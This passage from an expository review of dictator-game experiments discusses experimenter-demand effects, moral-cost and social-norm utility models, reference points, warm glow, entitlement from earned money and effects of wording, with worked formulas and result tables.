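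But in the table, the strong request for more raised the mean gift by 15 percentage points, while the request for less lowered it by only 3. This fits poorly with the defence, because if dictators already believed that the researchers wanted generosity, asking for more should have had little effect and asking for less a large one. The drop may be small partly because dictators who already give nothing cannot give less.

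The taking effect also seems too large to come only from a change in what dictators thought the experimenter wanted. When List let dictators take $1, the mean transfer fell from 27 to 7 percent of their $5, or to 11 percent if takers are counted as giving nothing. This drop of 16 to 20 points is about as large as the 18-point gap between dictators strongly asked to give more and those strongly asked to give less, even though the taking option was added without comment. The comparison is rough because the requests were tested online with $1, while List's dictators had $5 in a university laboratory.

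More recent work has found even smaller demand effects. Woodley, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues (2025) ran three preregistered online experiments, including a dictator game, with 2,254 people in total, and told some participants the study's hypothesis. This changed participants' beliefs about the hypothesis but not their behaviour. Winichakul, Lezama and colleagues (2024) added strong messages to four classic experimental comparisons, both online and in a laboratory, and the messages never eliminated an effect or reversed its direction. An experimenter's stated wishes are therefore unlikely to explain a result as large as List's, but the message that a set of options conveys may still matter.

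### Money that dictators leave behind

Many of List's dictators took less than the rules allowed, which suggests that they care about something besides money even when the rules no longer encourage giving.

A defender of Bardsley can answer that the experimenter still sees the choice, and that taking a stranger's last dollar in front of a researcher is embarrassing. That is possible, but it makes the view harder to refute, because the experimenter's presence then explains both the gifts in one game and the restraint in the other. Two-thirds of List's dictators who had worked for their money neither gave nor took, which also shows that participants don't feel obliged to do something just because they can.

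### What the view predicts

The artefact view predicts that people who don't know they are in an experiment will give almost nothing, even if the options, the payoffs and the ownership of the money stay the same. Inequality aversion predicts no change in giving, because its formula includes only payoffs. An explanation based on social norms, meaning shared judgements of which act is appropriate, predicts a change only if people judge the two situations differently.

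Neither field experiment tests this prediction cleanly. Winking and Mizer changed both what people knew and how hard it was to share, and Stoop used money that belonged to the recipient. A better test would give everyone a windfall that is clearly theirs and the same easy, private way to share it, and would vary only whether they know about the study.

The view also implies that giving in the game should be a poor predictor of generosity elsewhere. Gurven and Winking, in *Collective Action in Action*, compared giving in several economic games with everyday behaviour among the Tsimane, who forage and farm in lowland Bolivia. They found no robust correlation with food sharing, shared labour or contributions to a feast. This fits Bardsley's argument but supports it only weakly, because one-off decisions are noisy measures and people may apply different norms to kin and neighbours than to an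 anonymous partner.

If a taking option reduces giving only because it changes what participants think the experiment is about, it should have no effect on people who don't know they are in an experiment. Neither Winking and Mizer nor Stoop compared rules with and without a taking option, so neither tested this.

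## The view that people weigh money against norms and moral costs

Other economists agree with Bardsley that gifts in dictator games depend on the environment, but they think that how much a person cares about acting rightly stays the same. In their view, people weigh money against how wrong an act seems, and gifts vary because keeping all the money can seem worse in one situation than in another.

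A researcher who decides after the experiment how wrong each act seemed can explain any result. The versions of the view differ mainly in how they deal with this problem.

### A moral term beside money

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, write the utility of person i as

Uᵢ(a, v, n, s) = Mᵢ(a, v, n, s) + Wᵢ(a, v)

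Here a is the act the person chooses, v is the size of the stakes, and W is the value of the money the act brings. M is the moral payoff. A negative M is a moral cost, the loss a person feels from an act they judge wrong, apart from any money lost. This cost grows with the harm the act does to others, the strength of the social norm or law against it (n), and how closely others are watching (s).

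A person with no moral concerns chooses the act that pays the most. Anyone else gives up some money to choose an act with a lower moral cost, and gives up more when the norm is stronger or others are watching more closely. This explains why a traveller tips in a restaurant they will never visit again, and probably tips more on a first date.

The option to take money affects behaviour through n, the norm term. According to Moffatt and Zevallos, List's interpretation of his experiment is that the norm depends on the available options. Keeping all her money is the meanest thing Ann can do if she can only give, but it looks more respectable if she can also take Ben's. Levitt and List accept that small changes to a laboratory game can drastically change measures of a person's generosity, but they deny that this makes preferences unstable. They argue that behaviour changes predictably when critical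 elements of the situation change.

The scrutiny term can also account for much of Bardsley's argument, since an experimenter who records every choice raises s. In a 2006 study, List had sports-card dealers sell cards in a laboratory, and those who received higher offers supplied better cards. He then sent buyers to approach dealers at a card show, where the dealers did not know about the experiment. There, price and quality were barely related, except where a buyer could have the card's quality checked and might come back. The dealers were the same kind of people in both settings, so the weaker link between price and quality is consistent with a fall in s. However, a card sale is a market transaction, and it may involve different norms from dividing a windfall.

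The formula predicts less than the phrase "predictable ways" suggests. Raising the stakes increases the pull of money, but it also increases the harm to the other person, and so the moral cost. Levitt and List expect the pull of money to outweigh the moral cost as stakes rise, but add that this need not always happen. They cite one dictator experiment in which the median offer fell from 40 to 20 percent when the stakes rose from $10 to $100, and another with no perceptible difference between $10 and $40. The formula fits both results, as it would any choice, because some M will always make that choice the best one. Testing the view therefore requires measuring M independently of the choices it is meant to explain.

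### Asking people what is appropriate

Krupka and Weber, in *Identifying Social Norms Using Coordination Games*, did this in 2013. They define a social norm as a collective judgement, N(a), which gives each available act a number from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). A dictator's utility is

u(a) = V(π(a)) + γN(a)

where π(a) is the money the dictator gets from act a, V is the value of that money, and γ is how much the dictator cares about following norms. A dictator with γ = 0 cares only about money. Because N belongs to acts, two acts that leave both players with the same money can have different values of N. That is impossible in Fehr and Schmidt's formula, which contains only payoffs.

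Krupka and Weber measured N with a coordination game, in which players win by giving the same answer as others. They didn't ask people for their own moral opinions, because people have nothing at stake when they give an opinion and others may not share it. The 199 raters read about a dictator's options and rated each as very inappropriate, somewhat inappropriate, somewhat appropriate or very appropriate. They knew that the experimenters would draw one option at random and pay them an extra $5 or $10 if their rating of it matched the most common one in their session. The payments didn't favour any particular answer, so the best strategy was to guess what everyone would recognise as appropriate. Krupka and Weber left out a neutral rating because raters might have chosen it simply as an easy answer to coordinate on. They scored the four ratings as −1, −1/3, 1/3 and 1 and averaged them.

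Each rater began with one of two games. In the standard game, the dictator has $10, the recipient has nothing, and the dictator can give any whole number of dollars. In the "bully" game, each player has $5, and the dictator can give or take up to $5. Both games allow the same eleven final divisions.

| Final division (dictator, recipient) | Act in standard game | N | Act in bully game | N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
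| $10, $0 | Give $0 | −0.80 | Take $5 | −0.90 |
| $9, $1 | Give $1 | −0.64 | Take $4 | −0.83 |
| $8, $2 | Give $2 | −0.44 | Take $3 | −0.67 |
| $7, $3 | Give $3 | −0.16 | Take $2 | −0.38 |
| $6, $4 | Give $4 | 0.14 | Take $1 | −0.09 |
| $5, $5 | Give $5 | 0.87 | Do nothing | 0.93 |

In both games the equal split is the most appropriate act and leaving the recipient with nothing is the least. The largest differences lie between them, where taking is about 0.2 worse than giving even though the players end up with the same money. (Raters also gave lower scores to gifts that left the recipient ahead, and disagreed more about them.)

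These ratings imply that more dictators should split equally in the bully game than in the standard game, because keeping $8 instead of splitting equally lowers the appropriateness rating by 1.60 points in the bully game and 1.31 in the standard game. They also imply that dictators who do not split equally should more often leave the recipient with nothing in the bully game. Taking $3 instead of $5 in that game raises the rating by only 0.23 points, compared with 0.36 for keeping $8 instead of $10 in the standard game.

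Krupka and Weber then had 106 other students play one of the two games, dividing real dollar bills between envelopes in private. Among dictators who left the recipient with $5 or less, 17 percent split the money equally in the standard game and 37 percent did in the bully game, as predicted. Among those who left less than $5, 40 percent (16 of 40) left nothing in the standard game and 52 percent (16 of 31) left nothing in the bully game. The second difference is weaker evidence because chance alone would produce a raw gap that large about one time in three, although the difference is significant in a regression that adjusts for class size.

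To estimate the weights, they assumed that V is proportional to money, so that u = βπ + γN, and that the probability of choosing an act is proportional to e^u. The best-fitting weights were β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858. An act rated 1 (very appropriate) has 2γ more utility than an act rated −1 (very inappropriate), so the average dictator would pay 2γ/β = $5.66 to do the first instead of the second.

Putting these weights and the ratings back into the formula shows how much of the difference between the games they account for.

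| Recipient ends up with | Standard game, actual | Standard game, formula | Bully game, actual | Bully game, formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31% | 23% | 30% | 24% |
| $1 to $4 | 46% | 48% | 28% | 40% |
| $5 | 15% | 19% | 33% | 27% |
| More than $5 | 8% | 10% | 9% | 10% |

As the formula predicts, dictators in the bully game move from the middle to the equal split, while the share who leave nothing hardly changes. But the average amount left for the recipient rose from $2.46 to $3.11, which is more than the formula implies (a rise from about $2.70 to $2.88). The observed difference is imprecise because each game had only about 50 dictators, so this gap does not refute the formula. Still, Krupka and Weber go too far when they write that differences in norms can almost entirely explain such changes in behaviour.

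### One person, one γ, two choices

The raters also judged List's games. Their average appropriateness rating for giving nothing was −0.75 when dictators could only give and −0.26 when they could also take $1. Ratings for small gifts rose too, while those for gifts of $2.50 or more barely changed.

Suppose Ann has $10 and Ben has $5, as in List's experiment, and Ann can transfer whole dollars. She values each dollar at 1 and has γ = 2 in both games. The numbers are illustrative, but the ratings for giving nothing are close to the real ones.

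| Ann's transfer | Ann keeps | N if she can only give | Utility | N if she can also take | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −$1 | $11 | not allowed | | −0.90 | 9.20 |
| $0 | $10 | −0.75 | 8.50 | −0.25 | **9.50** |
| $1 | $9 | −0.20 | 8.60 | 0.10 | 9.20 |
| $2 | $8 | 0.50 | **9.00** | 0.50 | 9.00 |
| $3 | $7 | 0.80 | 8.60 | 0.80 | 8.60 |

Ann gives $2 when she can only give, and nothing when she can also take. (Gifts above $3 are never best, because even a rating of 1 would add only 2 to her utility.) In the first game, giving $2 improves her rating by 1.25 points, which is worth $2.50 to her, more than the $2 she gives up. In the second, it improves her rating by only 0.75 points, worth $1.50, so she keeps the money. She does not take Ben's dollar, because the lower rating would be as bad for her as losing $1.30.

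Ann switches from one old option to another when a new option is added, which violates Sen's consistency condition. No fixed α and β in Fehr and Schmidt's formula could produce that switch. But she would give up the same amount of money for a point of appropriateness in both games.

It is unclear how many of List's dictators behaved this way. Krupka and Weber, who analysed the dictators' individual choices, report that more of them took the dollar than gave nothing. Since 30 of the 46 did one or the other, at most 14 (30 percent) can have given nothing, about the same share as in the baseline. This supports the reading of Cox and colleagues over the one that List's published averages suggest. It doesn't rule out switches like Ann's, because some dictators may have switched from giving money to giving nothing while others switched from giving nothing to taking.

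### Starting points and the dislike of taking

Other economists have built their accounts around who holds the money at the start, which the bully game changes. One older idea is impure altruism, in which people care what the recipient ends up with and also enjoy giving, a pleasure economists call warm glow. Korenok, Millner and Razzolini (2014) point out in *Taking, giving, and impure altruism in dictator games* that impure altruism could explain List's result if not taking feels the same as giving. A dictator who could take $5 and doesn't would already get the warm glow of giving $5, and so would have less reason to give more.

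A simple way to write the idea is

U = v(x, y) + g · (dollars given) − c · (dollars taken)

where x and y are the final payoffs of dictator and recipient, g is the warm glow from each dollar given, and c is the discomfort from each dollar taken, which economists call cold prickle. If g and c are equal, every extra dollar the recipient ends up with adds the same amount to the dictator's utility, whether she gives it or refrains from taking it. Who starts with the money then makes no difference. If c is larger than g, dictators should leave more when they would have to take.

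Korenok, Millner and Razzolini tested this by varying how much of the $20 started with the recipient. As that share grew, the recipient's average payoff rose from $4.05 to $5.01, $5.61 and then $6.59. It dipped to $6.31 when the recipient started with all $20, but that drop could easily be chance. They conclude that not taking is not equivalent to giving, and that the results fit a cold prickle stronger than the warm glow.

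The finding does not hold in every setting. Grossman and Eckel (2015) found no difference between giving and taking when the recipient was a charity that the dictator had chosen. The formula fits the experiment with moving starting points, but it can't explain List's results. His players started with the same amounts in every group, so under the formula, adding an option to take doesn't change the utility of any gift and gives a dictator no reason to switch from giving $2 to giving nothing.

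Cox and colleagues therefore combine the starting point with the choice set. They assume that people judge a division against a moral reference point, r, which is a pair of payoffs, one for each player:

r = λP + (1 − λ)e

Here, e is what the players hold at the start, and λ is a weight between 0 and 1 that can differ between people. P is the pair of minimal payoffs. Each player's minimal payoff is what that player gets when the other gets the most the rules allow.

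Minimal payoffs might matter because they affect whether a gift shows concern for the recipient. Suppose Ann splits $10 by keeping $6 and giving Ben $4. She has been kind to him if the rules allowed her to give him nothing, but as selfish as she could be if they guaranteed him at least $4.

In List's experiment, the endowment e is always $10 for the dictator and $5 for the recipient. The dictator's minimal payoff is $5 in all three treatments, which is what she keeps if she gives as much as she can. The recipient's minimal payoff is $5 in the baseline, $4 in Take ($1) and zero in Take ($5). With λ = 0.5, the dictator's part of the reference point is always $7.50, while the recipient's is $5.00 in the baseline, $4.50 in Take ($1) and $2.50 in Take ($5).

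The theory's central assumption, which Cox and colleagues call moral monotonicity, is that choices follow the reference point. If it moves in one player's favour, that player should end up with at least as much as before. One formula with this property is

U = w₁(r) · u(x₁) + w₂(r) · u(x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the two payoffs, u is the value of money, and each player's weight w rises with that player's reference payoff. In List's experiment, the weight on the recipient falls as the taking option grows, and so should the transfer, as it did.

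The theory has an advantage over ratings because anyone can work out e and P from the rules without asking people what they think. But it predicts only the direction of a change unless someone also estimates λ and the weights. Its fit to List's results doesn't test it, because Cox and colleagues designed the theory with those results in mind.

### Predicting choices in new games

In a stricter test, Krupka and Weber used the weights from their own two games, β = 0.656 and γ = 1.858, to predict the choices of different dictators in experiments that others had run. They combined these weights with norms for each new game, which they took from the judgements of raters who had not made the choices.

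When Lazear, Malmendier and Weber let dictators skip a $10 game and keep the full $10 without the recipient hearing of it, a majority skipped it, and average sharing fell by about half. The raters scored skipping at −0.07 and playing but keeping everything at −0.82, although both pay the same. With the weights from the standard and bully games, this difference in ratings is worth about $2.10 to a dictator. That is more than the $1 that a third of the dictators in Dana, Cain and Dawes's experiment paid to leave without the recipient hearing of the game, so the formula can also explain their choice.

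They made similar predictions for List's baseline and Take ($1) games and for an experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang. In that experiment, dictators did not know how their choice would affect the recipient but could find out by clicking a button. Many didn't click, and selfish choices became more common. The formula predicted that fair choices would become much less common and that many dictators would choose not to find out.

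The formula got the direction of the change right in all three cases, but it generally predicted too much fair behaviour in games with $5 stakes. It also predicted results that the researchers already knew, and they chose these experiments because the results were puzzling. The raters and the weights were independent of the choices, which is a safeguard, but only the bully game produced new choices to compare with ratings.

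The formula also depends on its weights being stable across experiments. When the weights are estimated separately for each experiment, people would give up $5.66 to act very appropriately instead of very inappropriately in the standard and bully games, $5.68 in the skipping experiment and $2.67 in List's. Krupka and Weber describe the weights as fairly constant, because none of the differences in β or γ is statistically significant when they allow both to vary by experiment. But the gap between $5.66 and $2.67 is almost three times its standard error, if the two estimates are independent.

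List's dictators divided $5, and the others divided $10. As a share of the money, the price is almost the same, at 57 percent in the standard and bully games and 53 percent in List's. People may weigh norms against the fraction of the money at stake rather than the dollar amount. Krupka and Weber mention scale but leave the question open. Levitt and List cite a fall in offers at $100, which suggests that the fraction isn't constant either.

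Each game had different dictators, so a constant γ would describe only the group average. The results show that two groups facing different rules can behave as if they had the same average concern for norms, but they can't show that any one person keeps the same γ from one game to the next.

The raters were probably not just reporting what they expected dictators to do, because they agreed that the equal split was the most appropriate act, and most dictators chose something else. Erkut, Nosenzo and Sefton (2015), in *Identifying social norms using coordination games*, collected ratings separately from dictators, recipients and people with no stake in the game, and found the same norms in each group. So dictators do not seem to skew their ratings in their own favour.

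Neither point fully answers Bardsley. Raters might think it appropriate to give money in the standard game because the experiment offers only a chance to give, which suggests that a gift is expected. In that case N measures the cue that Bardsley described, and the two accounts predict the same behaviour in the laboratory. Their predictions differ for people who don't know they are in a study. If people also hold the norm outside the laboratory, a taking option should change their behaviour there too.

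Cox and colleagues tested reference points in an experiment at Georgia State University, where 306 dictators each decided twice how to divide $30. For some, the second set of rules removed the more generous options, which raised the dictator's minimum payoff by $8. For others, it kept the options the same but moved $8 of the starting money from one player to the other.

Removing the generous options raised what dictators kept from $19.63 to $20.53. The 90-cent rise was significant in a t-test (p = 0.006, one-sided) and borderline in a sign test (p = 0.056), which counts only the direction of each person's change. Moving the starting money, the other part of the reference point, changed what dictators kept by only 12 cents, which could easily be chance.

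The 12 cents is much less than the results of Korenok and colleagues would predict. In their experiment, moving $20 of the starting money from the dictator to the recipient raised the recipient's payoff by $2.26, or about 11 cents per dollar moved. At that rate, moving $8 would raise it by about 90 cents. The dictators at Georgia State may have tried to act consistently, because each of them made both decisions, and they could change the division by at most $8. Either of these could have hidden an effect of the starting point, but the Georgia State experiment gives little support to the idea that taking feels much worse than failing to give.

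The recipient's minimal payoff mattered more. Cox and colleagues compared two groups of dictators who started with $19 while the recipient had $11. In one group, the recipient could end up with as little as $3, and in the other the recipient was sure of at least $11. Dictators in the second group kept about $2.20 less, after an adjustment for the different limits on what they could keep. The theory predicts this difference, whereas a dictator who judged only final payoffs would choose the same division in both groups if both allowed it.

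They also used data from earlier experiments with two games related to the dictator game. In the investment game, a first player can send part of $10 to a second player, the experimenter triples it, and the second player can send some back. The moonlighting game also lets the first player take money. First players who did not take sent an average of $5.97 in the investment game and $4.00 in the moonlighting game. This also fits moral monotonicity, and if anything the comparison understates the drop, because it leaves out everyone who took. But first players may also have expected different responses from second players in the two games, so this evidence is less direct than that from dictator games.

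Reference points of this kind cannot explain one result in List's experiment. The reference point r was the same in the Take ($5) and Earnings groups, so the theory predicts the same choices in both, but dictators in the Earnings group, who had worked for their money, took much less. Krupka and Weber's formula could explain the difference if people judge it worse to take money that the recipient has worked for.

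## Earned money and the view that entitlement changes what is fair

People who think it worse to take money that someone else earned may also think it more acceptable to keep money they earned themselves. On this view, a fair person should treat earned money and windfalls differently. If Ann gives Ben $2 of a windfall but nothing from her wages, her sense of fairness explains the difference.

In the study *Ownership Intuitions and their Effects on Allocations in the Dictator Game*, people read a story about a ritual in which an old man provides money for one person to divide with another. Sometimes the ritual stopped early, and the readers had to say who owned the money at that point. Their answers suggest that people think the money still belongs mainly to the old man, who stands in for the experimenter, unless the person dividing it has worked for it. A dictator who hasn't earned the money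 may therefore feel that she is handing out someone else's.

A simple way to write the view, for a sum of $10, is

U = x − (x − m)²/6

where x is the money Ann keeps and m is the amount she thinks it fair for her to keep. Just above m, another dollar is worth more to her than the added unfairness costs. At $3 above m the two are equal, so she stops there.

If the $10 is a windfall, she thinks half is fair (m = 5), so she keeps $8 and gives $2, which is close to the usual gift. If she earned it, m is 10 and she keeps it all. If Ben earned it, m is 0, so she keeps $3 and leaves him $7. I chose the 6 in the formula only to make the windfall gift $2, and the other two results follow.

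Ann cares about fairness equally in all three cases, and only m changes. A purely selfish dictator would keep everything in all three.

### Earning the right to decide

Dictator game researchers took this idea from bargaining experiments. In 1982, Hoffman and Spitzer had pairs of people negotiate face to face over $14. One person in each pair, chosen at random, was the controller, who would get $12 if the two could not agree. All 12 pairs split the money evenly, so every controller accepted $7 when they could have had $12. In a 1985 experiment, controllers had to win the role in a contest, and the instructions stressed that they had earned it. Only 4 of 22 pairs then split evenly.

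Hoffman, McCabe and colleagues (1991), in *Preferences, Property Rights and Anonymity in Bargaining Games*, extended the test of earned roles to the dictator game, in the same project that produced the double-blind envelopes. In each session, twelve people answered ten questions about current events, and the six with the best scores became dictators. The instructions presented the game as a sale in which the dictator named a price and the recipient had to pay it. Dictators who had earned the role gave significantly less than those who got it by chance (p = 0.01). Of those who had earned it, more than a fifth still gave $3 or $4, but only 4 percent gave $4 and none gave half.

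These dictators had earned their position, but the $10 still came from the experimenter. They had also read that high scorers "earned the right" to the better role, and Hoffman and colleagues acknowledged that people could take this as a hint about how to behave. This was partly why they developed the double-blind game.

Their evidence for the same effect in the ultimatum game was weaker, with p = 0.04 when the instructions described a division of $10 and p = 0.21 when they described a sale. *The Entitlement Effect in the Ultimatum Game* reports three later experiments, with more than 1,250 participants, that did not replicate it. Proposers who feel entitled to more may still make generous offers because they fear rejection, so these results do not carry over directly to dictator games.

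### Earning the money itself

Cherry, Shogren and Frykblom (2002), in *Hardnose the Dictator*, had dictators earn the money they divided, either $10 or $40 depending on how well they did on a quiz. Among the dictators who then chose with complete anonymity, 95 percent gave nothing. Engelmann and Strobel (2007), in *Preferences over Income Distributions*, report that the share was 92 percent among low earners and 97 percent among high earners, and that nobody gave more than a fifth of the money.

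Secrecy alone does not explain how little dictators give from money they have earned. In the 1996 experiment by Hoffman, McCabe and Smith, dictators had complete anonymity and a windfall, and about 60 percent gave nothing. Engelmann and Strobel put the figure at about a third for the classic game, where dictators have a windfall without complete anonymity. Comparisons between separate studies are only a rough guide, but Cherry and colleagues also report that, even without full anonymity, dictators with earned money were more selfish than those in earlier studies.

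Meta-analyses also find that dictators give less when they have earned the money. Lehtinen reports that this effect is significant in Engel's data, and that dictators also took less when the recipient had earned the money, though this effect is only weakly significant. Umer, Kurosaki and Iwasaki (2022), in *Unearned endowment and charity recipient lead to higher donations*, later found the same difference between earned and unearned money.

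It is less clear why dictators give less when they have earned the money. Cherry and colleagues argue that people behave as game theory predicts, which here means selfishly, only when they have a legitimate claim to the money. On that reading, people are selfish all along, and a windfall hides it. On the entitlement view, dictators who earned the money keep it all because they think they don't owe the other player any of it.

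The main objection to the entitlement view is that work may only give dictators an excuse. A dictator may want to keep the money whether or not she earned it, and "I earned it" lets her do so without feeling mean. Many dictators in the experiment by Dana, Weber and Kuang avoided finding out how their choice would affect the recipient, so some people seem to welcome an excuse for selfishness. When only the dictator works, someone who believes that work creates a claim and someone who wants an excuse make the same choice. Having the recipient do the work can separate these motives, because a dictator who holds that belief should then give more.

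### When the recipient earns the money

Oxoby and Spraggon (2004), in *Yours, Mine, and Ours*, ran this test with 168 pairs of students. In one condition, the recipient took a 45-minute exam of 20 questions from graduate admissions tests. Eight or fewer correct answers produced $10, 9 to 14 produced $20, and 15 or more produced $40. A dictator in another room then had up to ten minutes to review the exam, learned how much money the recipient had produced, and divided it. In a second condition the dictator took the exam, and in a third nobody did and the sum was random. Unlike Hoffman and colleagues, Oxoby and Spraggon avoided the word "earned" throughout.

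None of the dictators who had taken the exam gave anything. There were 24 of them, judging by the sizes of the other groups, and each had earned at least $20. About a quarter of the 61 dictators who received a windfall gave nothing.

| Money to divide | Mean gift, windfall | Mean gift, recipient earned it | Gave more than half, windfall | Gave more than half, recipient earned it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
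| $10 | 24% | 28% | 0 of 20 | 2 of 16 |
| $20 | 20% | 46% | 0 of 23 | 11 of 35 |
| $40 | 20% | 64% | 0 of 18 | 20 of 32 |

When the recipient had produced $40, dictators left them about $25.50 on average, compared with $8 from a windfall of the same size. Looking for an excuse to keep money can't explain the extra $17.50. The usual formula for inequality aversion can't explain these gifts either, since it never predicts giving more than half. The illustrative formula above, set to match a windfall gift of 20 percent, predicts a gift of 70 percent when the recipient has earned everything, which is not far from the observed average of 64 percent.

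Recipients could produce $10 without answering any question correctly, and dictators treated those in the $10 row almost exactly as they treated recipients of a windfall. Dictators seem to have responded to evidence of work, and sitting the exam made little difference by itself.

Dictators kept everything they had earned themselves but left recipients only 46 or 64 percent of what the recipients had earned. They may have applied the entitlement principle in good faith, even though this difference looks self-serving. In the formula, Ann keeps $3 more than she thinks is fair, whoever did the work. This reduces what she gives when the recipient earned the money, but has no effect when her fair share is already the whole sum.

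Oxoby and Spraggon interpret the large gifts as reciprocity. Recipients knew that a dictator would divide whatever they produced, so working hard meant trusting a stranger. The dictators may have been rewarding that trust. They may also have been grateful, since the recipient's work created the money that both of them shared. Either motive would raise gifts even if dictators did not believe that work gave recipients a claim to the money. An experiment that told recipients about the dictator only after the exam could separate the explanations, because their work would then show no trust.

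Oxoby and Spraggon describe an earlier experiment by Ruffle that had a similar result with smaller sums. Recipients took a quiz, and the dictator had $10 to divide if the recipient scored in the top half and $4 otherwise. On average, dictators gave 45 percent to high scorers, 23 percent to low scorers and 34 percent when the sum was set at random. Low scorers received a smaller share than recipients who had done nothing, which fits the idea that people judge what a recipient deserves. A poor score may also have given dictators a reason to keep more.

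Whether people respect claims to unearned money is less certain. *Thou shalt not steal* (Faillo et al., 2018) lists eleven dictator game studies whose results suggest some respect for property and five that found no aversion to taking.

### Equal work and the option to take

Entitlement might also explain why a taking option reduces giving. Cappelen, Nielsen and colleagues (2012), in *Give and Take in Dictator Games*, suggested that dictators with a windfall don't know how much of it is theirs, and look to the rules for guidance. A dictator who can only give may conclude that both players have an equal claim, and split the money. If she can also take, she may conclude that she is entitled to the whole sum, so the taking option would raise m in the formula.

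If that is right, the taking option should stop mattering once everyone knows who is entitled to what. Cappelen and colleagues tested this with four groups. In the Give group, the dictator provisionally had 200 Danish kroner and the recipient 100, about $50 in total, and the dictator could transfer up to 100. In the Take group, the dictator could also take up to 100. The Work-Give and Work-Take groups had the same options, but each player first earned 150 kroner by counting orange cells in a grid and giving 12 correct answers within five minutes. Because both players had done the same work for the same pay, it should have been clear that their claims were equal.

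| Group | Dictators | Share who gave | Mean transfer (kroner) | Median transfer (kroner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give | 111 | 74% | 29.0 | 30 |
| Take | 109 | 34% | −21.3 | 0 |
| Work-Give | 106 | 71% | 30.6 | 40 |
| Work-Take | 104 | 36% | −24.4 | 0 |

The taking option lowered the share of givers by 40 percentage points when participants had not worked beforehand and by 35 points when they had. Cappelen and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about entitlement cannot explain the effect. The comparison is not very precise, and the data would also fit an effect about 22 points weaker or 13 points stronger after work than without it. Even the weaker effect would be substantial.

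The test depends on the work having settled who was entitled to what. The rules may have made this unclear again, because they assigned 200 kroner to one player and 100 to the other after each had earned 150. But they did the same in Work-Give, where dictators gave about as much as they did from a windfall.

The experiment also shows that the effect is not limited to students in a laboratory. Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, sent letters inviting randomly selected adults aged 21 to 84 to play online. Only the office could link a player's code to a name. The drop in giving did not differ significantly by gender, age or education. Cappelen and colleagues think it may reflect a norm that depends on the options, as List and Bardsley suggested, or a wish to show that one is not entirely selfish. In the second case, a dictator who could take money but doesn't has already shown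 that she is not entirely selfish, so she has less need to give.

The two groups without a taking option also test the objection that work lowers gifts by giving dictators an excuse to keep the money. Every dictator in Work-Give had worked and could have told herself that she had earned the money. If any work could supply an excuse, gifts should have been lower than in Give, but they were not. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that dictators with a windfall already thought the two players had equal claims, so equal work changed nothing. Work therefore seems to lower gifts when it gives the dictator a better claim than the recipient.

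Entitlement can explain why the source of the money matters, but it does not explain why the option to take matters. Each recipient had earned 150 kroner, but recipients ended up with an average of about 76 in Work-Take, compared with 131 in Work-Give. If dictators had a fixed idea of what equal work deserves and gave it a fixed weight, recipients would have ended up with the same amount in both groups.

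### Which principle?

People who agree that work matters may still disagree about what it entitles them to. Suppose Ann and Ben do the same job for half an hour, and the experimenter pays Ann $10 and Ben $5. One person might say that everyone should get the same, and another that people should keep what they were paid. A third might say that pay should follow effort, so Ann has no right to the extra $5 she got by luck. Ann and Ben would each get $7.50 under the first and third principles, but the third would give Ann more if she had worked twice as long as Ben.

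In *The pluralism of fairness ideals* (2007), Cappelen, Drange Hole, Sørensen and Tungodden distinguished three views of fairness. Strict egalitarians want equal shares regardless of what anyone did, libertarians think people should keep what they produce, and liberal egalitarians think people should be held responsible for their choices but not their luck. Two dictators who care equally about fairness may therefore give different amounts of the same earned money. This is one reason Cappelen and colleagues paid both players the same in Denmark, whereas List had paid dictators twice as much as recipients for the same work.

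Principles also differ between societies. Jakiela compared dictator games with windfalls and with earned money, and asked whether people in farming villages hold an egalitarian ideal that ignores where income comes from. According to *Economic status and the acknowledgement of earned entitlement*, university students in the United States and Europe have repeatedly rewarded effort and productivity in experiments, and Jakiela's US students responded strongly to whether the money was earned, while the villagers did not. This suggests that earning is not an excuse that anyone would use to keep money. It could still be an excuse for the students, though, because an excuse has to be one that other people accept, and "I earned it" may be a poor excuse in a village where people expect the fortunate to share.

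This variety makes the unanimous result in the exam experiment suspicious. The recipients never had a chance to take the exam, so a strict egalitarian should have given them something, and a liberal egalitarian might have. Yet all 24 dictators gave nothing. With so few dictators, the true share of givers could be as high as 12 percent, but Cherry and colleagues also found that only about 5 percent gave when dictators had full anonymity. Either nearly all of these students believed that people may keep whatever they earn, or some who would normally favour sharing found it easy to set that preference aside.

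A third person with no money at stake could help to show whether dictators who earned their money and give nothing are acting on principle or using their work as an excuse, because she needs no excuse herself. If she divides earned money between two strangers and gives nearly all of it to the one who earned it, the dictators' choices reflect a principle that others share. If she gives the other stranger a substantial share, at least some of the dictators were using their work as an excuse.

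## Changes of wording alone and the view that words carry value

Earning the money changes the facts that a fair person might respond to, whereas a change of wording leaves Ann with the same money, recipient and options.

Few experiments change only the wording. List added an option that let dictators reach payoffs the baseline ruled out, so his results can't show what words do by themselves. Other researchers compare a give frame, in which the dictator holds the money and may pass some on, with a take frame, in which the recipient holds it and the dictator may take some. Capraro, Vanzo and Cabrales (2021) point out in *Playing with words* that the two frames allow the same final divisions but differ in who starts with the money.

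| What the experimenter does | Possible final payoffs | Who holds the money at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a taking option, as List did | Change | Stays the same |
| Switches from a give frame to a take frame | Stay the same | Changes |
| Replaces a name or a verb in the instructions | Stay the same | Stays the same |

### Six verbs for one choice

The most direct test of a single word comes from Capraro and Vanzo (2019), in *The power of moral words*. American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, acting as dictators, chose whether they or the recipient would get 50 cents. With only two options, Capraro and Vanzo could change one verb and leave the rest of the instructions alone, which is hard to do when dictators can choose any amount.

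One group chose between "Steal from the other participant" and "Don't steal from the other participant". Other groups read "take", "demand", "give", "donate" or "boost" instead of "steal". With "give", "donate" and "boost", the generous option was to do the act and the selfish option was not to do it. Capraro and Vanzo also varied the order of the options, but this made no difference. They removed duplicate entries and anyone who couldn't say which option paid each player more, leaving 567 of 727 responses, or about 95 per verb.

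Overall, 14.1 percent of dictators gave the money away. Capraro and Vanzo report the shares for "steal" and "boost", and the other four follow from their regression coefficients.

| Verb | Share who gave the money away | Moral gap, compared with "boost" |
|---|---|---|
| Steal | 29.5% | +0.77 |
| Take | 15% | +0.44 |
| Demand | 15% | +0.28 |
| Donate | 12% | +0.16 |
| Give | 9% | +0.11 |
| Boost | 5.0% | 0 |

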